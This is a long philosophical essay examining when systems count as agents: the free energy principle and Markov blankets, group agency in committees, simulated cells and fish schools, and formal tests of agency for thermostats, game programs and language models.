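Planning requires a quantity that looks ahead. Expected free energy scores a course of action a by the sensory states s it would probably lead to:

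EFE(a) = E[−ln p(s)] − E[KL(p(η | s, a) ‖ p(η | a))]

The first term, the expected cost, is high when an option is likely to lead to outcomes with low p(s), so p(s) serves as a set of preferences. The second is the expected information gain, which is how much the outcome is expected to change beliefs about the outside. A program built on active inference calculates the whole expression for each option and favours the option with the lowest value.

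Suppose a gull can eat a crumb or fly up to see whether the fishing boats have landed at the north or the south quay, which it considers equally likely. Its preferences give the crumb a probability of 0.4 and each of the two views of the boats 0.3. The gull chooses the action with the lower expected free energy, which here is the negative log of the outcome's preferred probability minus the expected information gain. Eating brings no information about the boats, so it scores −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Looking scores −ln 0.3 − ln 2 = 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51, so the gull looks. Once it knows where the boats are, looking again would bring no information and score 1.20, so the gull eats.

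Friston and colleagues describe a simulated viewer driven by curiosity alone, with no preferences. It has to decide whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated, but sees only a small part of the face at a time. It moves its gaze to wherever it expects to learn most, and avoids returning to the spot it has just looked at, much as people do.

Using one distribution for both what is probable and what is preferred works well in a program whose designer chooses the distribution, but less well when we infer something's preferences from what usually happens to it. For example, a prisoner sees the walls of her cell every day, but she doesn't want to.

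### From having a blanket to inferring

The free energy principle is more ambitious than these methods for building programs, because it is meant to apply to things nobody programmed. Friston and colleagues argue for it in roughly four steps, which concern whole histories of states, not states at a single moment:

1. Given the history of the blanket, the internal and external histories are independent.
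2. For each blanket history, there is therefore a most likely internal history and a probability distribution over external histories.
3. If different blanket histories have different most likely internal histories, each of these internal histories identifies one distribution over external histories. We can call this distribution the thing's belief about the outside.
4. This belief is the posterior, so the KL term is zero and free energy equals surprisal. The most likely internal history has the lowest surprisal, so it also has the lowest free energy.

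The first step assumes that the system follows fixed laws over the period in question, apart from random fluctuations. The fluctuations must be Gaussian, their statistics must not depend on the system's state, and those affecting internal, external, sensory and active states must be independent of one another. Internal and external states must also not affect each other directly. The third step assumes that each blanket history has a different most likely internal history, which is true of many systems but not all.

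An older version of the argument concerns states at a single moment and has three conditions, which Pearson (2026) lists in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*. The probabilities of the system's states must not change over time, internal and external states must be independent given the blanket, and a smooth function must relate their expected values given the blanket.

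Both versions of the argument define the internal states' beliefs as the correct posterior, so they don't independently show that those beliefs are correct. Something on its most likely path therefore can't misread its blanket the way a weather forecaster can misread her instruments. Random fluctuations may push it off that path, but a theory of agents needs a fuller notion of error, because agents' actions have to be able to fail. Friston and colleagues claim only that internal states look as if they were inferring what is outside.

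### Why a wall isn't enough

The left room meets all three conditions of the older version. The temperatures keep the same probabilities over time, and the wall makes the rooms independent. If the wall is b degrees warmer than usual, the expected temperature of each room is b/2 above its average, so a smooth function relates these two expected temperatures. We can therefore describe the air in each room as holding a belief about the air in the other.

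Neither room is an agent, because the air has no goal and nothing it does could count as a failure. Having a Markov blanket doesn't show that something is alive or acts, even if every living system has one, as *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues. Pearson reports a similar complaint by Raja and colleagues (2021), who call the argument the "Markov blanket trick". If we may choose a blanket after seeing how something behaves, we can redescribe almost any behaviour as inference.

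### Inert, active and strange things

Friston and colleagues don't count everything with a blanket as an agent. They distinguish several kinds of thing, which they call particles whatever their size:

- Inert things have no active states, so nothing inside them affects what is outside.
- Active things have active states.
- Conservative things are active things on which random fluctuations have almost no effect, perhaps because they are large enough for the fluctuations to average out.
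- Strange things are conservative things whose active states don't directly affect their internal states.

We can't observe the inside of an inert thing through its effects, so we could never tell whether it was inferring anything. Friston and colleagues conclude that claims about minds can only concern active things, and that the free energy principle therefore doesn't imply that everything has a mind. A conservative thing always follows its most likely path, so it appears to choose whatever has the lowest expected free energy, and seems to seek what it prefers and look for information.

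Friston and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for strange things, and say even these only "look as if they have agency". A strange thing's internal states must infer its actions from its senses, just as they infer what is happening around it, so it has beliefs about what it is doing. In their example, a fish expects the water to carry it to where food enters its mouth, and its movements make this come true, so to us it seems to hunt for food. The fish needn't know that it is the one acting, although it could learn this.

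This classification excludes the left room because it isn't strange. Even if we record the faces of the wall separately and ignore fluctuations, the left face directly warms the air on the left. But a thermostat that heats more the colder it gets seems to qualify. Its thermometer is sensory, its control unit is internal and its heater is active, and the heater affects the control unit only by warming the air around the thermometer. Friston and colleagues accept that a thermostat has a weak sort of sentience, by which they mean behaviour based on inference, not feeling. For them, richer sentience means representing more of the world and looking further ahead. Their idea of an agent is therefore much wider than Barandiaran and colleagues' strict one, which excludes the thermostat because somebody else sets the temperature.

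### Blankets in models and boundaries in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) think that talk of blankets mixes up two ideas. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. In an example adapted from his, a burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house, and movement or a power surge may set off the alarm. The Markov blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, once the alarm has gone off, knowing whether there was a surge changes the probability of movement.

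Bruineberg and colleagues use "Pearl blanket" for the variables in a model that make the others irrelevant, and "Friston blanket" for a supposed real boundary between an agent and its environment. A power surge can be in the Pearl blanket of a movement, but nobody would say it is part of the movement's physical boundary. They also distinguish inference with a model, in which a scientist uses the model to learn about something, from inference within a model, in which the thing itself infers. Only inference within a model could show where an agent ends, and it needs philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't provide.

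Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings. He compares this to the number 1, which is the same number whether we are working with the natural numbers, where nothing lies between 1 and 2, or the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He also reads the free energy principle as physics rather than metaphysics. On his instrumentalist view, scientific models are useful fictions, so there is no deep difference between inference with a model and inference within one.

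This is a reasonable defence of blankets as a scientific tool, but if a blanket is a useful fiction, finding one can't show that a company or a cell is literally an agent, only that it is useful to model it as one. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) describes a range of positions between the two readings. That is plausible, since a model can capture a real boundary more or less accurately, but we would still need to know how accurately a particular blanket does so.

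### How common are blankets?

Other critics doubt the mathematics itself. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai, in *A technical critique of some parts of the free energy principle* (2021), found that different papers defined Markov blankets in ways that weren't equivalent. They also found that a central step, which rewrites the equations of motion of a system with a blanket, fails without further assumptions, and gave counterexamples to the original free energy lemma. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that these observations concerned an early formulation.

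Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2022) studied simple linear systems with weak connections to see how many meet the assumptions. They found that blankets arise only under special conditions, and that suitable systems also had to lack the asymmetries between perception and action that living things normally have. This is awkward for a theory of agency, because an agent is supposed to drive some of its exchanges with its surroundings.

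The two rooms show how easily a blanket can disappear. If we double the variance of the random disturbances in the left room and change nothing else, the rooms still exchange heat only through the wall. But once we know the wall's temperature, they have a small correlation of about −0.035, so they are no longer independent. The unequal disturbances have put the system out of equilibrium, as living things always are. According to *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), the mistaken expectation that we can identify a blanket from the connections alone comes from Pearl's networks, whose arrows never form loops. This works in such networks, but it may not work in systems with feedback.

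Defenders have two replies. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are rare in small systems but essentially all sufficiently large systems have them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) reports a mathematical proof of this, though for "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. The second reply, from Friston and colleagues, uses histories instead of momentary states. If we know the full history of both faces of the wall, the rooms are independent again, even with unequal disturbances.

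Both replies make the principle more general, but they also make blankets less useful for identifying agents. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one hardly distinguishes a fish from the water around it.

### Spots that divide

Pearson tested the older condition on simulated chemical spots that look a little like organisms. In his simulation, two chemicals diffuse and react, and one of them forms spots that grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die. Using 96,315 records of individual spots, he measured the dependence between the average concentration inside a spot and the average in a ring just outside it. He measured it in nats, a unit of information, where zero means independence.

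Without information about the boundary, the dependence was 0.075. Taking into account the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised it to 0.130, when it should have fallen close to zero if the flow were a blanket. The flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, much as the alarm depends on both movement and power surges, so once we know the flow, we can infer more about one side from the other. Taking into account the concentrations at the boundary instead reduced the dependence, but only to 0.061.

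Pearson then took into account a band of the surroundings as well as the flow, and measured the dependence between the inside of the spot and whatever lay beyond the band. A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels. For comparison, he repeated the test on disks of the same size where there was no spot:

| Width of band | Spots | Disks without a spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 8 pixels | 0.09 | 0.02 |
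| 16 pixels | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 24 pixels | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The negative values are noise in the estimates. A band about as thick as the spot's radius acts as a blanket, but an empty patch needs only a thinner one. The blanket comes from how chemicals spread, not from anything special about spots.

Pearson also calculated a free energy for each spot. It rose as a spot approached division and fell when it divided, as one might expect of a sign of life. But a simple measure of how far the spot's shape differed from the average did the same, and the equations that produce the spots do not refer to inference. A free energy that changes in the expected way is therefore not evidence that anything is inferring.

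The test is limited because Pearson's simulation lacks the random fluctuations that the principle assumes, and because he compared averages at single moments. A defender could say that the spots' histories might pass even though their momentary states failed. But passing wouldn't show that the spots were agents, since empty patches might pass too.

### What the mathematics leaves out

The philosopher Kathryn Nave, in *A Drive to Survive* (2025), argues that the free energy principle misses what distinguishes living things. An organism must keep rebuilding itself through metabolism, or it will soon stop existing. López-Díaz and Gershenson draw on her work when they say that free energy can't be used to identify which systems produce their own boundaries. Pendulums, candles and power grids may all fit the same kind of description as organisms. The two authors therefore treat Markov blankets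 and active inference as tools for studying an agent once we have identified it on other grounds.

Defenders could reply that a blanket can remain while its parts change. That would answer an objection based only on the turnover of matter, but it wouldn't fully answer Nave's, because matter also passes through a candle flame, and the flame has no stake in staying alight.

Recent work hasn't settled the dispute, but much of it makes modest claims. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) recommends active inference for building robots, but says only that systems which maintain themselves can be described as if they minimised free energy, "under suitable assumptions". *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses Markov blankets to identify types of object, and acknowledges that these types depend on the environment. In *Is the 'Agent'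 Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025), who work at the Active Inference Institute, warn against confusing a model with the system it describes when we speak of that system's beliefs.

Engineers can use the theory in this modest form without deciding what agents are. A robot programmed to minimise expected free energy calculates with probabilities, so its designers can point to the numbers that serve as its beliefs and preferences. With a cell or a fish, we have to find out whether anything inside it plays that role. We also have to ask where the blanket came from, because a cell builds its own membrane, whereas a builder put up the wall between the rooms.

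## Can a group be an agent in active inference?

Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that Markov blankets are nested within one another, from molecules such as DNA up to social systems. Each cell in an organ has its own blanket, and the cells together form a larger unit that also has one. The same is true of the organs in an animal and the animals in a group. If this is right, a group can be an agent in the same way as a cell, on a larger scale.

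Their main reason is that we can tell the organs in a body apart, which they think implies that each has a blanket. But even the wall between two rooms is a blanket, so having one isn't enough to make something an agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues recognise this problem and require more than a blanket. Two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam can come to swing in time because each moves the beam, which moves the other. The beam is a blanket between them, but the clocks perform only "mere active inference". In adaptive active inference, a system also compares the probable results of different actions, as an animal does when it keeps away from a riverbank. The whole must also influence its parts, as a committee would if its earlier decisions affected how its members now vote.

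Kirchhoff and colleagues admit they haven't shown that nested blankets emerge by themselves. Even if such blankets were found, they might not be additional things in the world. According to *Answering Schrödinger's question*, moving from one level of blankets to the next changes only our description of a system.

### A committee and a crowd

De Vries sets out when we can describe several active inference agents as one larger agent. He divides each member's senses and actions into those that face other members and those that face the outside. The outward-facing ones make up the group's blanket, and everything that passes between members is inside the group. He then gives three conditions:

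- E1, blanket-mediated coupling: members affect one another only through what they do and perceive, not through a direct link between their internal states.
- E2, timescale separation: each member's own inference runs faster than the exchanges between members, so its quick changes average out and we can describe the group by slower variables.
- E3, collective steady state: the probabilities of the various states of the group and its surroundings stay the same over time.

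Suppose a committee of five has a secretary who reads and answers its letters. Its members can't read one another's minds, so they have to talk, as E1 requires. But the group has a blanket only if their talk stays among them. If a passer-by hears the argument through an open window and shouts back, the air connects the inside of the committee directly to the outside. This happens all the time in a crowd on a public square, where a shout reaches demonstrators and police at once. We could count everything outsiders can hear as outward-facing, but then little would be left inside the crowd except what goes on in people's heads.

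The committee satisfies E2 if its members get their papers a week early and make up their minds before they exchange views. It may fail in a heated meeting where members interrupt one another before anyone has finished thinking. A panicking crowd fails for the same reason, but a crowd waiting quietly for a concert may pass.

A committee that has dealt with similar business every month for years comes close to the steady state that E3 requires, whereas a crowd that gathers at noon and is gone by evening doesn't. But a committee appointed to choose one new headteacher also disappears when its work is done, and that would be a strange reason to deny that it was an agent. De Vries claims only that the three conditions are enough for the larger description, so a group that fails them may still be an agent.

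Meeting the three conditions doesn't establish much either. If a committee member buys a sandwich on her way home, she is acting on the world outside the committee, so the purchase seems to belong to the committee's blanket as much as the secretary's letters do. A modeller can exclude it only if she already knows which of the members' acts are the committee's. French's decision structure identifies those acts by specifying who has authority to do what, but none of the three conditions concerns authority.

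### Cells that expect to have a place

Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, tried to show that a group can assemble its own blanket. They simulated sixteen cells that could move around on a plane. A cell could become one of three types, and each type gave off its own chemical signal, which faded with distance. All the cells started with the same expectations about signals from other cells:

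| Type of cell | Types from which it expects signals |
|---|---|
| Internal | internal, active |
| Active | internal, active, sensory |
| Sensory | active, sensory |

Each cell inferred its type from the signals it received, gave off the matching signal, and moved to where its predictions were most accurate. The cells settled with an internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Palacios and colleagues hadn't specified the number or position of each type. The same arrangement formed from different starting positions, but it changed when the researchers altered how quickly the signals faded or how easily the cells moved.

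Palacios and colleagues then simulated sixteen such groups, which arranged themselves around one another in a similar way. To save computing time, they simulated the cells of only one group and assumed that the other fifteen behaved like its average. Every cell now also had expectations about its group's type. The cells quickly settled on their own types within the group but took longer to agree on the group's type, and free energy fell as the arrangement formed.

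The arrangement emerged from the simulation, but the blanket was largely built in. In the table, internal and sensory cells don't exchange signals, as required for active cells to stand between them. Every cell therefore began with the belief that it had a place in a blanket and only had to find out which. Palacios and colleagues suggest that evolution could supply such beliefs. That is plausible for the cells of one body, but committee members don't inherit a plan of their committee. The simulated cells also sensed only themselves and one another. The group had nothing outside it to sense or act on, so the simulation shows at most a boundary forming, not an agent.

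*A Variational Approach to Scripts* points to a further limit. In this kind of work, patterns emerge in a group only if all its members share the same model, and the group's free energy is then lowest where each member's is lowest. That excludes groups like the worker-owned company that gave up a pay rise against the wishes of all its members.

### From the members' beliefs to the group's

Other simulations don't give the members any beliefs about the group. In Heins, Millidge and colleagues' *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023), each simulated animal keeps track only of its average distance from its neighbours, and expects this to return to a certain value. In the simplest version, it changes its direction of travel in proportion to

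π(y′ − μ′)

Here y′ is how fast the distance is growing, μ′ is how fast the animal expects it to grow, and π is how reliable it takes its senses to be. The animal turns towards its neighbours if the distance grows faster than expected, and away from them if the distance grows more slowly or shrinks too fast. Earlier models of flocking had to assume this attraction and repulsion. In these simulations, groups stayed together, moved in a common direction or circled round a centre. How accurately a group made decisions depended on its members' beliefs about uncertainty.

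The flock therefore emerges from the individuals, and we can explain it entirely by what each animal expects, without treating the flock as an agent. The same caution applies to Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor's *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021). *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems* describes this model as showing how the behaviour of individual agents can come to fit with that of the whole group, so that collective intelligence emerges. But a group may do well at a task because its members fit together well, without the group itself having beliefs or goals.

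To find a group-level agent, we need a model of the group's own beliefs. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, derived one mathematically. They gave each agent two possible states, up and down, and let it see only its neighbours. The agent infers whether its neighbourhood as a whole is up or down, and goes up with the probability it assigns to "up":

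P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γD)))

D is the number of neighbours that are up minus the number that are down, γ is how far the agent trusts them, and ζ is any bias it starts with. If an agent with no bias and a γ of 0.5 has three of its four neighbours up, then D is 2 and the agent goes up with a probability of about 0.88.

If the agents update one at a time, each overall pattern of ups and downs appears, in the long run, as often as a standard physics model predicts. If we then fix the states of some agents, the patterns among the others eventually appear with the correct probabilities given those fixed states. The whole group can therefore be described as performing inference, although no agent has a model of the whole group.

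This derivation is exact, but it doesn't support the claim by some proponents of active inference that a group of such agents always forms a larger agent. Heins and colleagues designed the agents so that the two levels would match, and they call the match "very fragile". If all the agents update at the same time, the group follows a different set of probabilities. The group also makes inferences only about the states of its own members, which is very different from a committee finding out about the world.

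*As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) takes an empirical approach to this question, studying a population of active inference agents that can be mapped onto a single group-level agent. Such a mapping shows that we can describe the group as an agent, but we still have to ask what we gain by doing so.

### What a school of fish knows

*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) treats a group as having beliefs about something outside it. Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dark water. A single fish can't tell in which direction the water gets darker, but a school can follow a moving patch of shade. In the simulation, no fish performs inference. Each one swims faster in the light and slower in the dark, stays near its neighbours and tends to swim in the same direction as they do.

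The school's evidence lies in the differences between the speeds of its members. For two fish, i and j, on a line running east,

v(i) − v(j) ≈ κ θ (x(i) − x(j))

where v is speed, x is position and θ is how quickly the water gets darker towards the east. The number κ is negative because darkness slows the fish down. Suppose κ is −2 and the eastern fish, which is 5 units ahead, swims 1 unit per second more slowly. Then θ is about 0.1, so the water gets darker towards the east. A third fish off to one side supplies information about north and south. Heins makes an estimate for each part of the school and combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

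He simulated schools of 4 to 256 fish and compared the estimates with the true direction in which darkness increased. He measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For schools of 64, the average was 0.97, or an error of about 14 degrees. For schools of 256, it was only 0.54, or about 57 degrees, partly because a large school covers water in which the direction varies. The stated variance of the local estimates also became too small. It should on average equal their squared error, but with 128 fish the squared error was almost three times as large.

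Here Heins constructed the group-level model, rather than building it into the fish or deriving it from their rules as an exact equivalent. He hypothesises that the school's movements carry out the inference. The accuracy of the estimates can't settle whether they do, because a scientist who knew the speed and position of every fish could work out where the darkness was even if the school made no use of that information. When Heins shuffled the speeds among neighbouring fish before making his estimates, their accuracy fell almost to zero. This shows that the information lies in which fish are slow, but not that the school uses it.

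Predicting what the school does next is a better test, and Heins reports that the estimated direction, combined with a tendency to keep going the same way, does predict this. In a simulation, though, a group-level model can't predict better than the members' rules, because those rules produce everything that happens. At best it makes the same prediction with less work. With real fish, whose rules we know only roughly, it could do better, but it would also have to beat models that don't mention beliefs, such as a rule that the school turns towards its slower side. Their predictions could differ when the evidence is poor, because on Heins's model the school's estimate should affect its course less when the estimate is more uncertain, whereas the simpler rule, as it stands, doesn't take uncertainty into account. The causal test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose would go further by checking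 whether the model still predicts correctly when we intervene, for instance by slowing down all the fish on one side.

### When the members change

Palacios's cells and Heins's fish stay in the same groups throughout, but committees lose and gain members. De Vries defines the group's blanket by listing the outward-facing senses and actions of a fixed number of agents. If Ann leaves and Bob replaces her, the list changes, and we can't tell from the three conditions whether the new list describes the same group.

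We could define the committee's Markov blanket by posts instead of people, so that it includes whatever the secretary reads and writes, whoever holds the post. The blanket then survives when Bob takes over from Ann. But many committees have secretaries, and to pick out the right secretary next year, we must already know which committee is the same one.

Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that an agent's Markov blanket can change. The water boatman, an insect, uses tiny hairs to trap air bubbles so that it can breathe under water, and Kirchhoff and colleagues count these bubbles as part of its blanket. A caterpillar changes far more, since most of its body breaks down before it becomes a butterfly. Following Andy Clark, they identify the agent with the whole life cycle, not with any one form it takes. On this view, replacing one blanket with another is part of how the insect persists.

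This explains how an agent can survive such a change, but not which stages belong to the same agent. The caterpillars that hatch from the butterfly's eggs continue the cycle, yet they are new insects. We can exclude them by saying that a life cycle ends when the individual dies, but that uses the individual's identity to decide where the cycle ends. The same problem arises for a committee whose members leave to found another with the same rules.

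Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* offers a more precise method, an algorithm that takes data about many small elements and labels each one, at each moment, as part of an object's inside, its boundary or its surroundings. At the same time, it looks for laws that describe how these interact. Because the labels can change, the algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse even though a different piece is burning at each moment. Applied to a committee, it might label Ann as part of the boundary this year and Bob next year.

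This comes closer to a criterion of persistence, since it suggests that an object continues as long as the same laws describe it, even while elements enter and leave it. But the same laws can describe two objects, such as two fuses of the same make burning side by side. If our committee dissolves in June and five strangers adopt its rule book in September, the laws may fit both periods equally well, and we would still have to decide whether a committee can survive the summer without members. A committee might also vote, by its own procedure, to change how it makes decisions. The laws that describe it would then change, and the algorithm might label it a new object, although most people would say the old committee had changed its rules.

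## When is a machine or a program an agent?

Unlike a committee, whose members already have goals, a machine is made of parts that have none. If a machine is an agent, it must be because of how its parts work together, and perhaps also how somebody built or trained it. Philosophers often start with the thermostat, one of the simplest devices that seem to have a goal.

### Asking more of a thermostat

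A timer that switches the heating on at six every morning will do so even in a heatwave. A thermostat uses feedback, meaning the effects of its actions influence what it does next. It switches the heater on when the room is cold, and the rising temperature then makes it switch the heater off.

An intentional agent also needs representations and goals. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, describes a thermostat with one state that corresponds to the current temperature, 15 °C, and another to the set temperature, 25 °C. If it responded by cooling the room to 10 °C, and it wasn't broken, we couldn't make sense of it as a rational agent. We can make sense of an ordinary thermostat as one, but Laukyte warns that we are only describing it as if it were rational. It arguably does represent the temperature, since its reading can be wrong, for instance when the sun shines on it. But it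 responds to only one kind of change, so it is no more flexible than the sunflower, which Pettit doesn't count as an agent.

According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one in 1995. On the weak notion, an agent works autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to what it perceives, and takes the initiative. A thermostat doesn't meet this standard because, although it responds promptly, it never takes the initiative. The strong notion also requires states such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

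We could also require an agent to learn. A heating controller might record how long the house takes to warm up and start earlier on cold mornings. It would then change its own rules, although the people who live there would still choose the temperature.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders used similar criteria to define an agent as interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). They wanted to ask whether machines are moral agents without first settling whether machines have minds.

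Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features we choose to observe. One example is a machine that Donald Michie made from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, and after each game adds or removes beads so that successful moves become more likely. If we watch only the moves over many games, we see a player that improves. If we also watch the beads, we see a single rule that never changes, so the machine no longer seems adaptable.

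The definition is too broad because it doesn't mention goals. A river has no goals, but at a suitable level of abstraction it seems to meet all three conditions. It rises after rain, shifts its course between storms, and cuts new channels that change how it responds to the next rain.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put goals at the centre of their test. They compare two ways of explaining a thing's behaviour. If we treat it as a device, we look for rules that link what it receives to what it does. If we treat it as an agent, we look for a goal that it pursues more or less rationally. In simplified notation, Bayes' rule then gives

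P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour if the thing is an agent, averaged over its possible goals, and D is the probability of the same behaviour if the thing is a device, averaged over the possible rules. The formula assumes that both explanations are equally likely before the behaviour is observed.

A falling stone is easier to explain as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't account for its parabolic path. For a thermostat, "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple, so neither explanation is better. Orseau and colleagues contrast this with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. This network can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win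 at go" is very short.

They tried the test on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle could base each move only on its previous move and on which of six kinds of square it faced. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 281 trillion sets of rules. Treated as an agent, it could have any of the four balloons as its goal and could make mistakes. Each score in the table is the negative logarithm of the path's probability under that explanation, so a lower score means a better explanation.

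| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

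The straight path was over 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The triangle that took a roundabout route also counted as an agent, so an agent needn't be efficient.

The result of this test can depend on what we count as an input or an output, how we assume the surroundings work, and which goals we treat as possible. When Orseau and colleagues didn't allow the triangle to switch goals, the agent score for the path that changed direction rose to 92.1, and the device explanation scored better. The wall-follower might also have scored better as an agent if "avoid walls" had been on the list of goals.

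The test becomes harder to set up if we allow every rule that a computer could follow. Some of those rules simulate an agent with a goal, so a device explanation is at most a fixed amount more complicated than an agent explanation. No behaviour, however purposeful, could then be overwhelming evidence of agency. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. If this penalty is too heavy, everything looks like an agent, so they also propose a handicap for agents. They accept that the result is subjective, because it depends on what the observer assumes.

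### What if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop it. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that the test in *Agents and Devices* could count the rock as an agent, because that test is based only on what things actually do.

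Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four. Going left now gives it the better chance, 0.70. If the mouse learns this from repeated trials and starts going left, it is adapting to what its actions do.

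The same method can identify the mouse's goal. Suppose we change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

On this definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent. Like those in the rewired office building, it would keep switching on the heater even if the heater cooled the room. But if the designers had known that heaters worked this way, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

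They say much the same about most programs that learn from rewards. Suppose we train a program to play go, stop the training, and then change the rules so that whoever surrounds less territory wins. The program will go on surrounding territory and lose. If we train it again under the new rules, it will learn to avoid surrounding territory. So they count the training process as an agent, but not the finished program. *Agents and Devices*, however, treats AlphaGo's policy network as a clear case for the agent explanation.

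This seems too strict as an account of all agency. The finished program responds to an enormous variety of positions, including many never played before, in ways that tend to win. It can't adapt to new rules, but that seems to make it less flexible rather than show that it has no goal. The definition is more useful for explaining where a system's flexibility comes from. It is also easy to satisfy in a small way, because a thermostat that reversed its switch whenever heating made the room colder would presumably qualify.

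To apply the test, we need to be able to change how the world works and let the system find out. The proof that the method is correct also assumes that agents always choose the best option and never change their behaviour without a reason. Even then, the method merges a person and a robot into one agent if they share exactly the same goal. If one agent's choice affects only a second agent's reward, and the second agent's choice affects the first's reward, the method can also miss the first agent.

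The results also depend on which variables we include. If we leave out the mouse's choice and record only where it ends up, the method treats its position as the decision. If we leave out whether it gets the cheese, its position looks like the goal.

Another formal approach, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), is to check, regardless of how a system came about, whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. But even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, including "actions" that never affect anything outside it. So a system can have a consistent interpretation of this kind without acting.

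### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test could avoid choices like these. They start from conditions much like those of Barandiaran and colleagues, except that they list adaptivity separately, and claim that each one requires a decision on our part:

- Boundary: a person using a stick may or may not include the stick, and a learning program may include all of its network or only the last few layers.
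- Source of action: whether an action comes from the system depends on which causal variables we consider.
- Goal: some goal fits any behaviour, even that of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C.
- Adaptivity: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

Together these decisions make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues conclude that we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame. They call their argument philosophical and don't offer a formal proof.

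This point about adaptivity matters for language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. Suppose we tell one in plain English that two buttons in a game have swapped functions, and it starts pressing the other button. The model has adapted, as a person would, if we treat the instruction as information about how the world works, but if we treat it as just another input, the model is following the same fixed rule as before.

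The argument shows that we have to make choices, but it doesn't support Abel and colleagues' claim that all of them are arbitrary. For living things, the boundary may not be up to us, since a cell builds its own membrane. The argument is stronger for artefacts, whose boundaries usually depend on our interests. But however we define agency, an ordinary thermostat will keep cooling the room if we reverse its heater, and a go program trained only on the old rules will lose under the new ones. The frame determines which of these behaviours we count as evidence of agency.

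Abel and colleagues leave open how we should choose a frame, although they suggest that we could pick whichever one predicts or explains best. That would exclude the broken thermostat, since saying that it wants 20 °C tells us nothing new. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude the stone that is indifferent between all outcomes for a similar reason.

### Learning systems and language models

Philosophers disagree about whether programs that learn are agents. Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks those that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may even act for reasons. Leonard Dung prefers to describe agency by degree along several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and the ability to affect the world directly. For example,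 a Go program would score high on planning but has little direct effect on anything beyond the board, while a thermostat heats a room but does not plan.

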